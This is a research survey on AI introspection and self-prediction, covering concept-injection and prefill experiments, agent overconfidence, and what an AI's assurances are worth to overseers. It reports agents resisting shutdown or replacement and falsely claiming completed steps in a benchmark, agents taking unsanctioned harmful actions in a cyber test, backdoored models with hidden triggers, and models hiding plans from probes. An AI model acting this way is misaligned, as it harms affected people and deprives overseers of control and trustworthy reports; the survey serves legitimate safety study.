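Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and Opus 4 also did well. The other models did worse, and their success had little to do with their general ability. When Lindsey inserted nothing, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Base models, which have had only pretraining, reported nonexistent thoughts so often that their answers were uninformative.

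Some of the failures show that a state can affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. When Lindsey inserted "ocean", one model denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Models also needed to know what to look for. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 answers suggested that it had detected the insertion.

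Low detection rates may partly reflect training that teaches models to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B by removing a direction in its activations that drives refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. An overseer who asks a released model about its internal states may therefore learn less than the model could report.

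### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing reports of an intention. It has four steps:

1. The model reads a sentence and receives a request to say the first word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter writes the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread". Text that someone else puts in a model's turn is called a prefill.
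3. The experimenter asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually apologises and says it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the conversation but inserts the bread pattern into the activations for the original sentence, before the prefilled word.

Lindsey ran this experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. After the insertion, Opus 4.1 apologised significantly less often and said more often that it had meant the word. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind. In the bread example, it offered an explanation and then backed away from it.

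Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. Inserting a pattern for a different word, to test whether any disturbance would stop the model apologising, had a smaller effect than inserting the matching word's pattern. Inserting the bread pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on whether its earlier activations matched the word it had apparently said.

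Lindsey concludes that Opus 4.1 judges whether a word was its own partly by relying on its earlier activations, which contain its predictions of the next word. A model that only reread the sentence and worked out what it would have answered would give the same answer with and without the insertion, because the text is identical. A reader of the transcript can't see the activations, but a developer could examine them.

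This is good evidence of grounding, but the model's new answer was false. It had not chosen the word, and it claimed that it had because someone had altered the state its answer was based on. The inserted pattern could also make the sentence seem to be about bread, and so make the word a reasonable response, without representing an intention to say it. Lindsey accepts that his patterns may carry meanings he did not intend.

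All the models could to some degree represent a word on request, but inserting a word's pattern affected reports of intended words most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when Lindsey inserted the pattern slightly more than halfway through the network. Inserting it about two thirds of the way through, at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts, had no such effect. The two abilities probably use different mechanisms, so a model that is good at noticing an inserted concept may still be poor at reporting what it intends.

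### Replacing a stored intention

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a similar experiment without constructing an artificial pattern. They gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 answers to each request, its choice of topic varied much less than the base model's. They take this as a sign that Llama-3.1-70B settles on a topic before writing its first word.

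They told the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. Before it gave this verdict, they replaced its stored activations for the user's request with those from a more specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". This changed the verdict in both directions:

- When the model had freely chosen another food, the haggis activations could make it wrongly report a prefill. The same thing happened in all eight subjects tested, though the best moment for the replacement varied.
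- When the experimenters had prefilled "Haggis is", the model correctly reported it. After the replacement, it accepted the words as its own. Across five subjects, the probability of reporting a prefill started between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the other.

The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer. The model seems to compare its answer with the stored activations only when it has to give a verdict.

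However, those activations contain the user's request as well as any intention the model formed. Once the haggis request has replaced the open one, "Haggis is" is the correct way to begin the answer. The model could be checking whether its answer fits the request, without consulting an intention. A clearer test would keep the request the same and replace only the model's choice of food.

Models can also recognise some prefills when nobody alters their activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote text as if it came from a model but made it argue against the model's usual preferences, such as its preference for independent games over blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. With the most helpful prompt, it identified 95% of the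 prefills placed in its reasoning. But one of the main cues was a mismatch in style, which an outsider who knew how Claude writes could also notice.

### Labels that outsiders could predict

In some experiments, researchers have an unaltered model predict measurements of its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences with labels computed from its activations, then had it label new sentences. It did well, which seems to require access to those activations.

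Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel challenge this inference in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before any layer of the network has processed them. These classifiers predicted one set of labels at least as well as the model did. When they broke the link between another set of labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

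The same problem appeared in a test of how models resolve conflicts between what they learned in training and what is in a prompt. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris but be given a prompt in which it is Rome. A classifier given only the names of two places predicted a measure of the conflict about as well as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did. The tests therefore provide no evidence that the models were using their activations in some special way, though they may have been.

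Inserting a concept avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But Singh and colleagues argue that a model might report an inserted thought because its state is unusual in some general way. Lindsey's experiment could not rule out this explanation because the state was unusual only when he had inserted something.

Lindsey's main result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. To test whether the models could tell altered activations from a strange prompt, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an injected thought on these trials too. They still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when given the option of answering that the prompt had been manipulated. Llama tended to answer that someone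 had altered its activations, and Qwen that nothing had happened.

Nobody outside Anthropic can alter the activations of the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so Singh and colleagues could not check whether those models make the same mistake. Their results show that passing the original test does not prove that a model is sensitive to tampering, though the Claude models may be.

### Detecting that something is unusual

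In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald measured how well models can identify the concepts they detect. They inserted 821 concepts into two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. In 30 trials without an insertion, it never reported a thought.

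About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should instead have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald also separated detection from identification by prefilling the inserted word before asking the question. At every layer, this raised the rate of correct identification more than the rate of detection. They suggest the models first detect that something is wrong and then use other clues to guess what it is. Correct guesses may also come from the insertion itself, since adding a bread pattern makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has recognised anything.

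Some of the evidence on content is positive. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen-32B identified an inserted "programming" concept 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6% of the time, but these were also its usual wrong guesses when other concepts were inserted. The result for "love" is more convincing, because the model named it 38.9% of the time when it was inserted, about eight times as often as when it was not. The model showed little or no ability to identify "cats" or "bread".

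In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept at one of ten words and asked the model to say which word, or to answer "none", instead of identifying the concept. Averaged over several ways of labelling the words, Gemma 3 12B chose the right word 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten. These figures are for concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so they probably overstate how well the models would do with arbitrary concepts.

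Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection when a model detects a change in its own activations and its report depends on that change internally, rather than merely translating it into an answer. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but knowing that something is unusual is much less useful for predicting a choice than knowing which option the activations favour. An alarm might lead the overseer to look more closely at the coding agent without showing whether the agent will rewrite the test.

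The experiment on intended words is stronger in this respect. A pattern for the prefilled word affected the model's answer more than a pattern for a random word, so the pattern's content mattered. Adding an artificial pattern also made the model less likely to say that something had gone wrong, which general anomaly detection cannot easily explain.

### Reaching the right report by another path

An intervention can change both a state and the report about it without the report depending on the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. The risk-taking models described earlier may be an example. If finetuning taught them to call themselves "bold" separately from teaching them to take risks, they would still call themselves bold after something else had made them cautious.

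Morris and Plunkett first thought that Lindsey's detection result avoided this problem. A pattern derived from text in capital letters has nothing to do with tampering, so it seemed unlikely to make a model report tampering directly. The model's naming of the concept was much weaker evidence, because the pattern could directly cause the model to produce that name.

Derek Shiller objected in the comments on their post with the example of a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright has the patient say yes, so that the patient can then describe an aardvark. Similarly, a model inclined to talk about bread might say that it detects a thought because this lets it bring up bread.

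In response, Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread without saying yes. It still detected the insertion in 18% of 50 trials. This makes Shiller's explanation less likely, though he wanted more experiments before ruling it out.

Smaller models can seem to detect an inserted thought because the insertion makes them more likely to answer "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that insertions had this effect on Llama 3.1 8B whatever the question, even when it was about impossible things. Lindsey had found no such effect in Opus 4.1. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B showed a milder form. With one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported inserted thoughts more often.

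A general tendency to answer "yes" cannot help a model choose one of ten positions, as in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, or identify which of two sentences received the stronger insertion. Llama 3.1 8B could make the latter comparison, but only when the insertions were in early layers.

### Reports of how a model makes decisions

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), finetuned models reported the weights behind their choices of apartments and refrigerators. They may have learned those weights as facts, so it is harder to rule out bypassing, in which a model's report doesn't draw on the internal states behind its choices. The paper also found that further training made the reports more accurate.

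Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for internal differences between models whose reports are accurate and models whose reports are not. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose for 100 fictional characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine, but never trained it to describe the characters' preferences. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

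The researchers trained 32 pairs of models to choose for new characters, starting from these two versions. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version described its choices accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choices and to reports, and compared the two. The similarity score would be 1 if both tasks used the same parts in the same proportions. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

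This supports the idea that accurate reports and choices share a cause. It also suggests a way to check reports without knowing the right answers, which would help when a behaviour is too rare to observe. However, every accurate model came from the later version and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so the extra training could have made the two tasks more similar for some reason unrelated to accuracy. Even the accurate models may be recalling learned facts about a character.

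### Whether models can control their activations

Reports of an intention would be less trustworthy if a model could change the state it was reporting. Such a model might also be able to hide a plan from a probe. Lindsey had models write a sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly when they were told to think about it. When they were told not to, they often still represented it more strongly than other unrelated words.

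This may not require private access, because naming a word in a prompt can itself activate it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* set a harder task. Four Llama and Qwen models had to write the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. A probe calculated the score from their activations, for example by measuring how positive the sentence seemed. The models were told to raise the score but not what it measured.

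The models showed no reliable control over their activations. In one set of results, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive activations, negative activations or neither. Some comparisons in the full experiment were statistically significant, but the effects were small and varied between models and subjects. The models could respond to an instruction to think about something, but they could not consistently find and adjust a state that nobody had named.

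### From a present intention to a later act

Most of these experiments test whether a model can report something that has already happened, such as a word in the transcript or a change to its activations. A model that can report whether it meant "bread" has compared an earlier state with a word already in the transcript. To forecast its next word, it would have to report the content of an internal state without a word to compare it with. Naming inserted concepts is closer to forecasting, and models do much worse at it.

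Even a correct report of a model's present state may not predict what it will do, because its leaning can change while it reasons, as the experiment on tool calls suggested. And when a model chooses the same topic almost every time, as Llama often did, an overseer can predict the topic by sampling a few answers.

Occasional access could still improve a forecast. In the coding example, a quarter of the replays reached a state from which the agent repaired the program only 32% of the time. Suppose the agent recognised that state in 20% of cases, the rate at which Opus 4.1 recognised inserted concepts, and gave no false alarms. It would then warn the overseer in 5% of all replays. The overseer should lower their estimated probability of a repair from 0.80 to 0.32 after a warning, and raise it to only about 0.825 if there is none. Their average squared error would fall from 0.16 to about 0.148,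 compared with 0.083 if the agent always recognised its state.

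## Choices in long tasks and in situations not yet met

In the last example, the coding agent had already reached the state that would largely determine whether it repaired the program. Overseers often want a forecast much earlier. A company that gives an agent a week of work on Monday would like to know how it will behave on Friday, but replaying the week could cost more than the work is worth. If the situation is new to everyone, there are also no records to consult. Premise 3 of the first-person argument would be most valuable in these cases, if it were true.

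### Why forecasts get worse with distance

During a long task, information emerges that nobody had at the start. The coding agent may open a file on Wednesday and discover that the test it has to pass is wrong, or a user may say that the deadline has moved. Either event could change what the agent does next, and the agent can't take either into account on Monday.

Small chances of changing course also add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of sending the work in a different direction, only about 61% of runs will still be on their original course after 50 steps, and about 13% after 200.

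Most of the text that will shape a distant choice also does not exist yet. On long tasks, the text can become longer than the model can process at once. The harness then has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. A choice may therefore depend on how the model happened to word a summary days earlier.

Even perfect knowledge of its current state helps an agent less the further ahead it predicts. Suppose the coding agent always recognises whether it is in its better state, with a 96% chance of a repair, or its worse one, with a 32% chance. At each further step, its state has a 5% chance of being reset and drawn again at the original odds of three to one in favour of the better state. The chance of no reset after *n* steps is 0.95ⁿ, so as *n* grows, the best forecast moves from the rate for the current state towards the overall rate of 80%.

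| Steps until the choice | Best forecast from the better state | Best forecast from the worse state | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.132 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.160 |

An overseer who always states a probability of 0.80 has an error of 0.16, no matter how many steps remain before the choice. The agent's error is far lower than this at the moment of choice, but barely lower 50 steps before it.

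The 5% is arbitrary, and some tendencies last much longer. A model that rewrites any test it finds hard to pass on Monday will probably still do so on Friday. But a lasting tendency usually shows up in earlier runs, where an overseer can find it. The information available only to the agent is mostly about its current state, which fades. The exception would be a lasting tendency that no situation has yet brought out.

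### Agents forecasting their own success

The most direct experiments ask whether an agent will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models the same 100 programming tasks, which on average required changes to about four files. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, then estimated the probability that the first would succeed. It did this at different points:

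- Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code, but could not run or change anything.
- During the work, it saw the record so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the finished patch (the changes to the code) but not the test results.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% | Forecast at 50% | Forecast at 75% | Forecast from the finished patch |
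|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini had the largest gap between forecast and result for finished patches. Its average forecast of success was 77%, but only 22% of the patches succeeded. Before it began work, its average forecast was 99%. A forecaster who always stated 0.77 for Gemini would have an average squared error of about 0.47, while one who knew its record and always stated 0.22 would have an error of about 0.17.

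The models' confidence fell as they worked, but it fell by nearly the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so the drop was of little use in predicting the outcome. Gemini was a partial exception. Its chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, which would be 0.5 by guessing, rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point. Claude ended up less confident than its record justified.

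Seeing the finished patch did not help either. On the same measure, all three models did slightly better before the work began than after it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible patch makes the assessor more confident. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early assessor gave the agent a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find. The later assessor read a tidy-looking patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

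Asking the assessor to look for faults in the patch before giving a probability made it less overconfident, by up to 15 percentage points. Among the tasks that failed, the share with a forecast of 0.7 or higher fell from 72% to 45%. With Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell more for bad patches than for good ones (by 18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that the assessors were finding real faults, though chance could also explain the differences. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by almost the same amount for good and bad patches. An overseer could have made that correction without asking for faults, by adjusting the original forecasts to fit past results, and this would have left a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30.

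These assessors had the same weights as the agents that did the work, but not the activations that produced the patch. The experiment therefore tests what a model knows about work of its own kind, and is weaker evidence about access to a deliberation in progress. The record of past results gave the best outside forecasts, and other models forecast poorly. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

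### Training an agent's confidence on outcomes

Agents might forecast better if developers rewarded them for accuracy. Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) tests this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household chores described in text, text adventure games and a simulated shopping site. With each action, the model stated its confidence that it would eventually complete the task. Part of its reward increased as the squared error of that confidence fell.

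Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts. On new recordings, the model's chance of ranking a step from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the environment. But a simple predictor that used only how far the attempt had gone and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model in two of the three environments. The recordings also came from the model before training, so the trained model was judging an earlier version's work from a transcript, much as an overseer would.

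In all three environments, the untrained model's stated confidence predicted its success less well than a measure of how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, which anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate. After training, its stated confidence was the better predictor.

Hathidara then trained the model on its own live attempts at the household chores, with six attempts at each task. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Most usefully, Hathidara separated two skills that a single score combines: detecting that a task is hard, and detecting that the current attempt is going badly. From its first step, the trained model could identify tasks it was likely to fail. It had much more trouble identifying which of several attempts at the same task would fail,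 though there was some early sign of this ability in the text games.

An overseer can find out which tasks are hard by having the model try each of them a few times. Access to its current deliberation should let a model predict how one particular attempt will go, but the training helped least with those predictions. The model is small by current standards, so a larger one might learn more, and each version of the live training ran only once.

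### From success to conduct

An accurate forecast of whether an agent will succeed can still be useless for predicting how it will act. If the coding agent gives a 90% chance that the tests will pass, it may be right because it is going to rewrite the tests. Ability and the difficulty of the task largely determine whether the agent succeeds, but how it acts depends on which methods it is willing to use.

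*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, compares what agents said they would do with what they did. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, pass its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. The agent acts through simulated tools, and a set of rules checks the tool log for whether it took the necessary step. Language models then read the whole episode and judge whether the agent showed self-preservation, defined as behaviour, whatever its motive, that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining.

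Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of those 1,831 episodes. In 35%, the agent promised to take a step and never did. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have taken a step.

These figures come only from episodes in which the agent showed self-preservation, so they don't measure how reliable agents' promises are in general. Broken promises occurred in about 9% of all episodes. A broken promise may not be a failed forecast. The agent might have expected to keep its word, never have meant to, or stopped too soon. In all three cases, an overseer who relied on the promise would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept that some apparent self-preservation reflects limited ability, such as ending a conversation early.

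The scenarios also show why a forecast at the start of a task would have been difficult. In the 12 that the researchers wrote by hand, the agent's own checks reveal, partway through, that the right step will get it deactivated or restricted. Self-preservation blocked the step in 24% of episodes when the threat was permanent deletion and in 12% when it was restriction. An agent asked beforehand would not have had information about which threat it would face.

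An outsider would have had the same problem, but could have used the models' records. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models' ranking on one set of scenarios correlated at 0.74 with their ranking on the rest. So a record from familiar scenarios was quite informative about unfamiliar ones, at least when both came from the same benchmark.

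### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. It found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

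In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case in simulation. They started from a summary of the agent's work just before a harmful action and edited it to make it increasingly clear that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the action. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 said more often that the action would harm a real person, but it still continued with the action, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary.

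Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead with an action in circumstances where, when asked separately, they answered that it would cause harm. This gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked whether the person was real instead of whether the action would harm anyone.

The replays don't measure self-prediction directly, because a model can judge an action harmful and still expect to take it. Mythos 5 might have answered correctly if someone had asked whether it would go ahead. In short evaluations, though, models often seemed to answer questions about their future conduct by stating a policy, such as "I would not". A model that reasoned from "this would hurt someone" to "I would not do it" would have been wrong in most of these replays.

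The judgment also shifted during the task. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of some replays, it said more and more often that the person was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. They suspect a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model leans towards conclusions that let it finish the task. The summary from the original test had also described real people in terms that suggested they were simulated, and the researchers had to correct this before they began. A model asked at the start of a long task what it will do later would therefore be using a judgment that it might abandon along the way, partly because of its own notes.

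All the replays concerned cybersecurity and took place in simulated environments, which models sometimes recognised as simulated. This recognition also makes it harder for overseers to predict what models will do outside tests. In a larger set of simulated challenges, the Anthropic models that came after Mythos 5 took far fewer unsanctioned actions, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models believe are real.

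Models that held back also differed in their stated reasons. Some reasoned mainly that the action was harmful or outside their task, while others, including Mythos 5, reasoned mainly that practical obstacles stood in the way. Two such models could have equally clean records, but the one that held back because of obstacles would probably behave worse once they disappeared.

### Unknowing misalignment

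Overseers might sometimes expect bad conduct that the AI does not. In the speculative post *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* (4 December 2025), Alexa Pan calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. Such an AI is unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers about that future behaviour and the goals behind it.

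In one of Pan's examples, an AI works as a helpful assistant and never thinks about taking power, perhaps because its developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training data. Then it meets an opportunity too obvious to ignore, considers taking power for the first time and decides to try. Another AI might change after reflecting at length on its values, or after learning how people have treated AIs. A third might have a secret loyalty that it knows nothing about until it sees the password that activates it. An AI might also behave badly in strange situations that have never occurred to it.

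To predict what it would do in such a case, the AI would have to think of the situation and then imagine it well enough to react as it really would. Pan doubts that it could always do either. Overseers can instead stage the situation and watch. The models described earlier that had learned to take risks only after a greeting are consistent with this. Their reports gave only weak signs of the trigger, while anyone who tried the greeting could see its effect.

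Pan estimates how likely this is by supposing that a near-future AI is misaligned and asking whether three conditions hold:

1. The AI can't learn its values through privileged access to its internal states (25%).
2. It can't work them out by reflecting on its past behaviour or on what it would do in future situations (30%).
3. Humans can discover its values by experimenting on it, and it can't do the same (60%).

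Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Pan calls the figures very quick guesses and expects the probability to be higher for weaker AIs, or if developers deliberately keep an AI uninformed.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. A model that is poor at introspection may well be poor at reflection too. If the second figure rose to 50% for such models, the result would be 7.5%. The first figure also looks low for models like today's, which have had little success reporting their own tendencies without special training. But Pan is estimating for future systems, which may be better at it.

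The third condition could push the estimate the other way, because overseers may be as ignorant as the AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising Owain Evans's research for a podcast, describes a model that Evans trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes for other food. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. An overseer who never thought to mention the sea would have passed the model as safe, so the overseer's advantage here depends on guessing the right test.

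Pan's definition also compares confidence, while premise 3 is about accuracy. Suppose that 5 in every 100 AIs will behave egregiously. Overseers give every AI a 0.30 probability of doing so, and each AI gives itself 0.01. The five bad AIs are less confident of their future misconduct than their overseers, as the definition requires. Yet the AIs are more accurate across all 100, with an average squared error of 0.049 compared with the overseers' 0.11. Unknowing misalignment counts against premise 3 only if the overseers have evidence that distinguishes the dangerous AIs from the others, rather than just more worry about all of them.

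### Whether it matters that the AI does not know

Pan argues that an AI that does not know it is misaligned can still do harm, because it can act on a suspicion. If it thinks it might have some long-term goal, it has a reason to gain influence now in case it does, much as a person who suspects they will want children later may freeze their eggs. An AI could also cheat out of habit, without any belief about what it will do in other situations.

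An AI that cheated on a task might notice its cheating and conclude that it was misaligned. Pan finds this plausible but gives two reasons for doubt. Separate runs of a model may share no memory, so one run may never learn what another did. And an AI that knows it has cheated may not see this as much evidence that it would do something far worse.

An AI with so little self-knowledge could still be dangerous, because it could be poor at examining its own goals but good at strategy, hacking or persuasion. Pan grants that if an AI has had no chance to discover its goals, this is some evidence that its overseers' controls are working.

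An AI that does not foresee its own bad behavior might also be easier to catch, since it has no plan to hide. Pan accepts this for AIs that only cheat, but points out that several ways of catching a misaligned AI depend on its self-knowledge. A lie detector will not flag an AI that sincerely denies that it will ever behave badly. An AI also can't confess to conduct it does not foresee, and that conduct may never appear in its chain of thought. Premise 4 requires both honesty and accuracy, and honesty without accuracy would give no protection in these cases.

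A reader commented on the post that the case is easier to believe without Pan's assumption that a misaligned AI pursues its goals coherently in every context. A model may behave like one character at the start of a long task and like another, with different aims, hundreds of steps later. The first character might introspect accurately on its current state and still have no access to the second. Pan agreed. An honest and well-founded account that such an AI gave of itself early in a task might not apply to the character using the same weights later.

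## What an AI's assurance about itself is worth to an overseer

Even if an AI knew exactly what it would do, its overseers could be no better informed, because they have only its word, and a system that is going to misbehave can say "I would not" as easily as one that isn't. According to premise 4 of the first-person argument, overseers should give weight to an AI's reports about what it will do and may check it less. That is good advice only if systems that will behave well answer differently from systems that won't.

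### A denial that hardly changes the odds

Suppose that 2% of AI systems of a certain kind will commit serious misconduct, such as leaking a customer's data, if they get the chance. An overseer asks each of them whether it would. Among the systems that will behave well, 99% answer "I would not". Among those that will misbehave, 95% give the same answer. For 10,000 systems, the numbers would be:

| | Will misbehave | Will behave well | Share that will misbehave |
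|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "I would not" | 190 | 9,702 | 1.9% |
| Admits that it might | 10 | 98 | 9.3% |
| All systems | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

A denial should lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that a system will misbehave only slightly, from 2% to about 1.9%. An admission should raise it to about 9%, because systems that will misbehave say so five times as often as other systems wrongly say they will. Even so, 98 of the 108 admissions come from systems that will not misbehave.

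About 97% of the systems in this example correctly describe their future conduct. Their answers are still nearly useless, because an overseer who ignored them and expected every system to behave well would be right 98% of the time.

The overseer learns from the difference between the two denial rates, which is small here (99% versus 95%). The coding agent's announcement of a repair was much more informative because the corresponding rates were 95% and 10%.

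Asking again doesn't help much, because all of a system's answers come from the same weights, and a system that answers with a denial once will probably do so every time. If the answers were independent of each other, ten denials in a row would bring the credence down to 1.3%.

The example also shows how the two recommendations in premise 4 differ. An overseer who stopped checking the systems that answered "I would not" would miss 190 of the 200 dangerous ones. But an overseer with time to inspect only 108 systems would do well to choose the 108 that made an admission, because they include ten dangerous systems, while 108 chosen at random would include about two.

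For these calculations, an overseer needs to know how often each kind of system denies future misconduct, but confirmed cases of serious misconduct are rare. Researchers can train models to misbehave and then question them. The versions of GPT-4.1 that became harmful after training on wrong trivia answers mostly rated themselves as harmful, so a denial from such a model would be stronger evidence than in these calculations. But a model with a crude, general flaw may be much more open about it than one that has learned to hide its aims.

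### Ignorance and dishonesty weaken a denial in the same way

A system that will misbehave may deny it because it is lying or because it does not foresee what it will do, like the unknowingly misaligned AIs described earlier. The overseer cannot tell which from the denial alone. If a share *k* of these systems know what they will do, and a share *h* of those admit it, the denial rate among them is 1 − *kh*. This rate is 95% if 5% of them know and all of those admit it, if all of them know and 5% admit it, or if half of them know and a tenth of those admit it.

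The cause of false denials matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. If half of the dangerous systems know what they will do, training every system to be honest would reduce the denial rate among dangerous systems only to 50%. A denial would then lower the overseer's credence to about 1%, half its starting value. For a denial to lower it to 0.1%, about 95% of the dangerous systems would have to admit the danger, so almost all of them would have to both know what they will do and report it honestly.

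Some pressures raise the denial rate without any lying. Models already tend to predict less misconduct for themselves than for AI agents in general. Developers could accidentally raise the rate further by rewarding a model for answering "I would not" whatever it later does. The rate would then approach 100% for good and bad systems alike, and an overseer could not use the answer to identify a well-behaved system, even one that gave it sincerely and was right.

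### Explanations that help others predict a model

A bare assurance gives an overseer little to work with. An explanation of a past choice can be more useful, because someone else can use it to predict the next choice and see whether the prediction comes true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models in this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Some of the cases asked whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would leave, and others were moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The test had four steps:

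1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will answer in a similar case, such as a patient who differs in one or two respects.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation.
4. The researchers put the similar case to the first model and compare its answer with both predictions.

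Each model's score was the share of the possible gain in a predictor's accuracy that its explanations achieved. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they gain 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 33%. All 18 models' explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%.

To test whether any plausible explanation would have helped, whoever wrote it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the top three models in each family for this comparison, and the table gives the average scores.

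| Model family | Its own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

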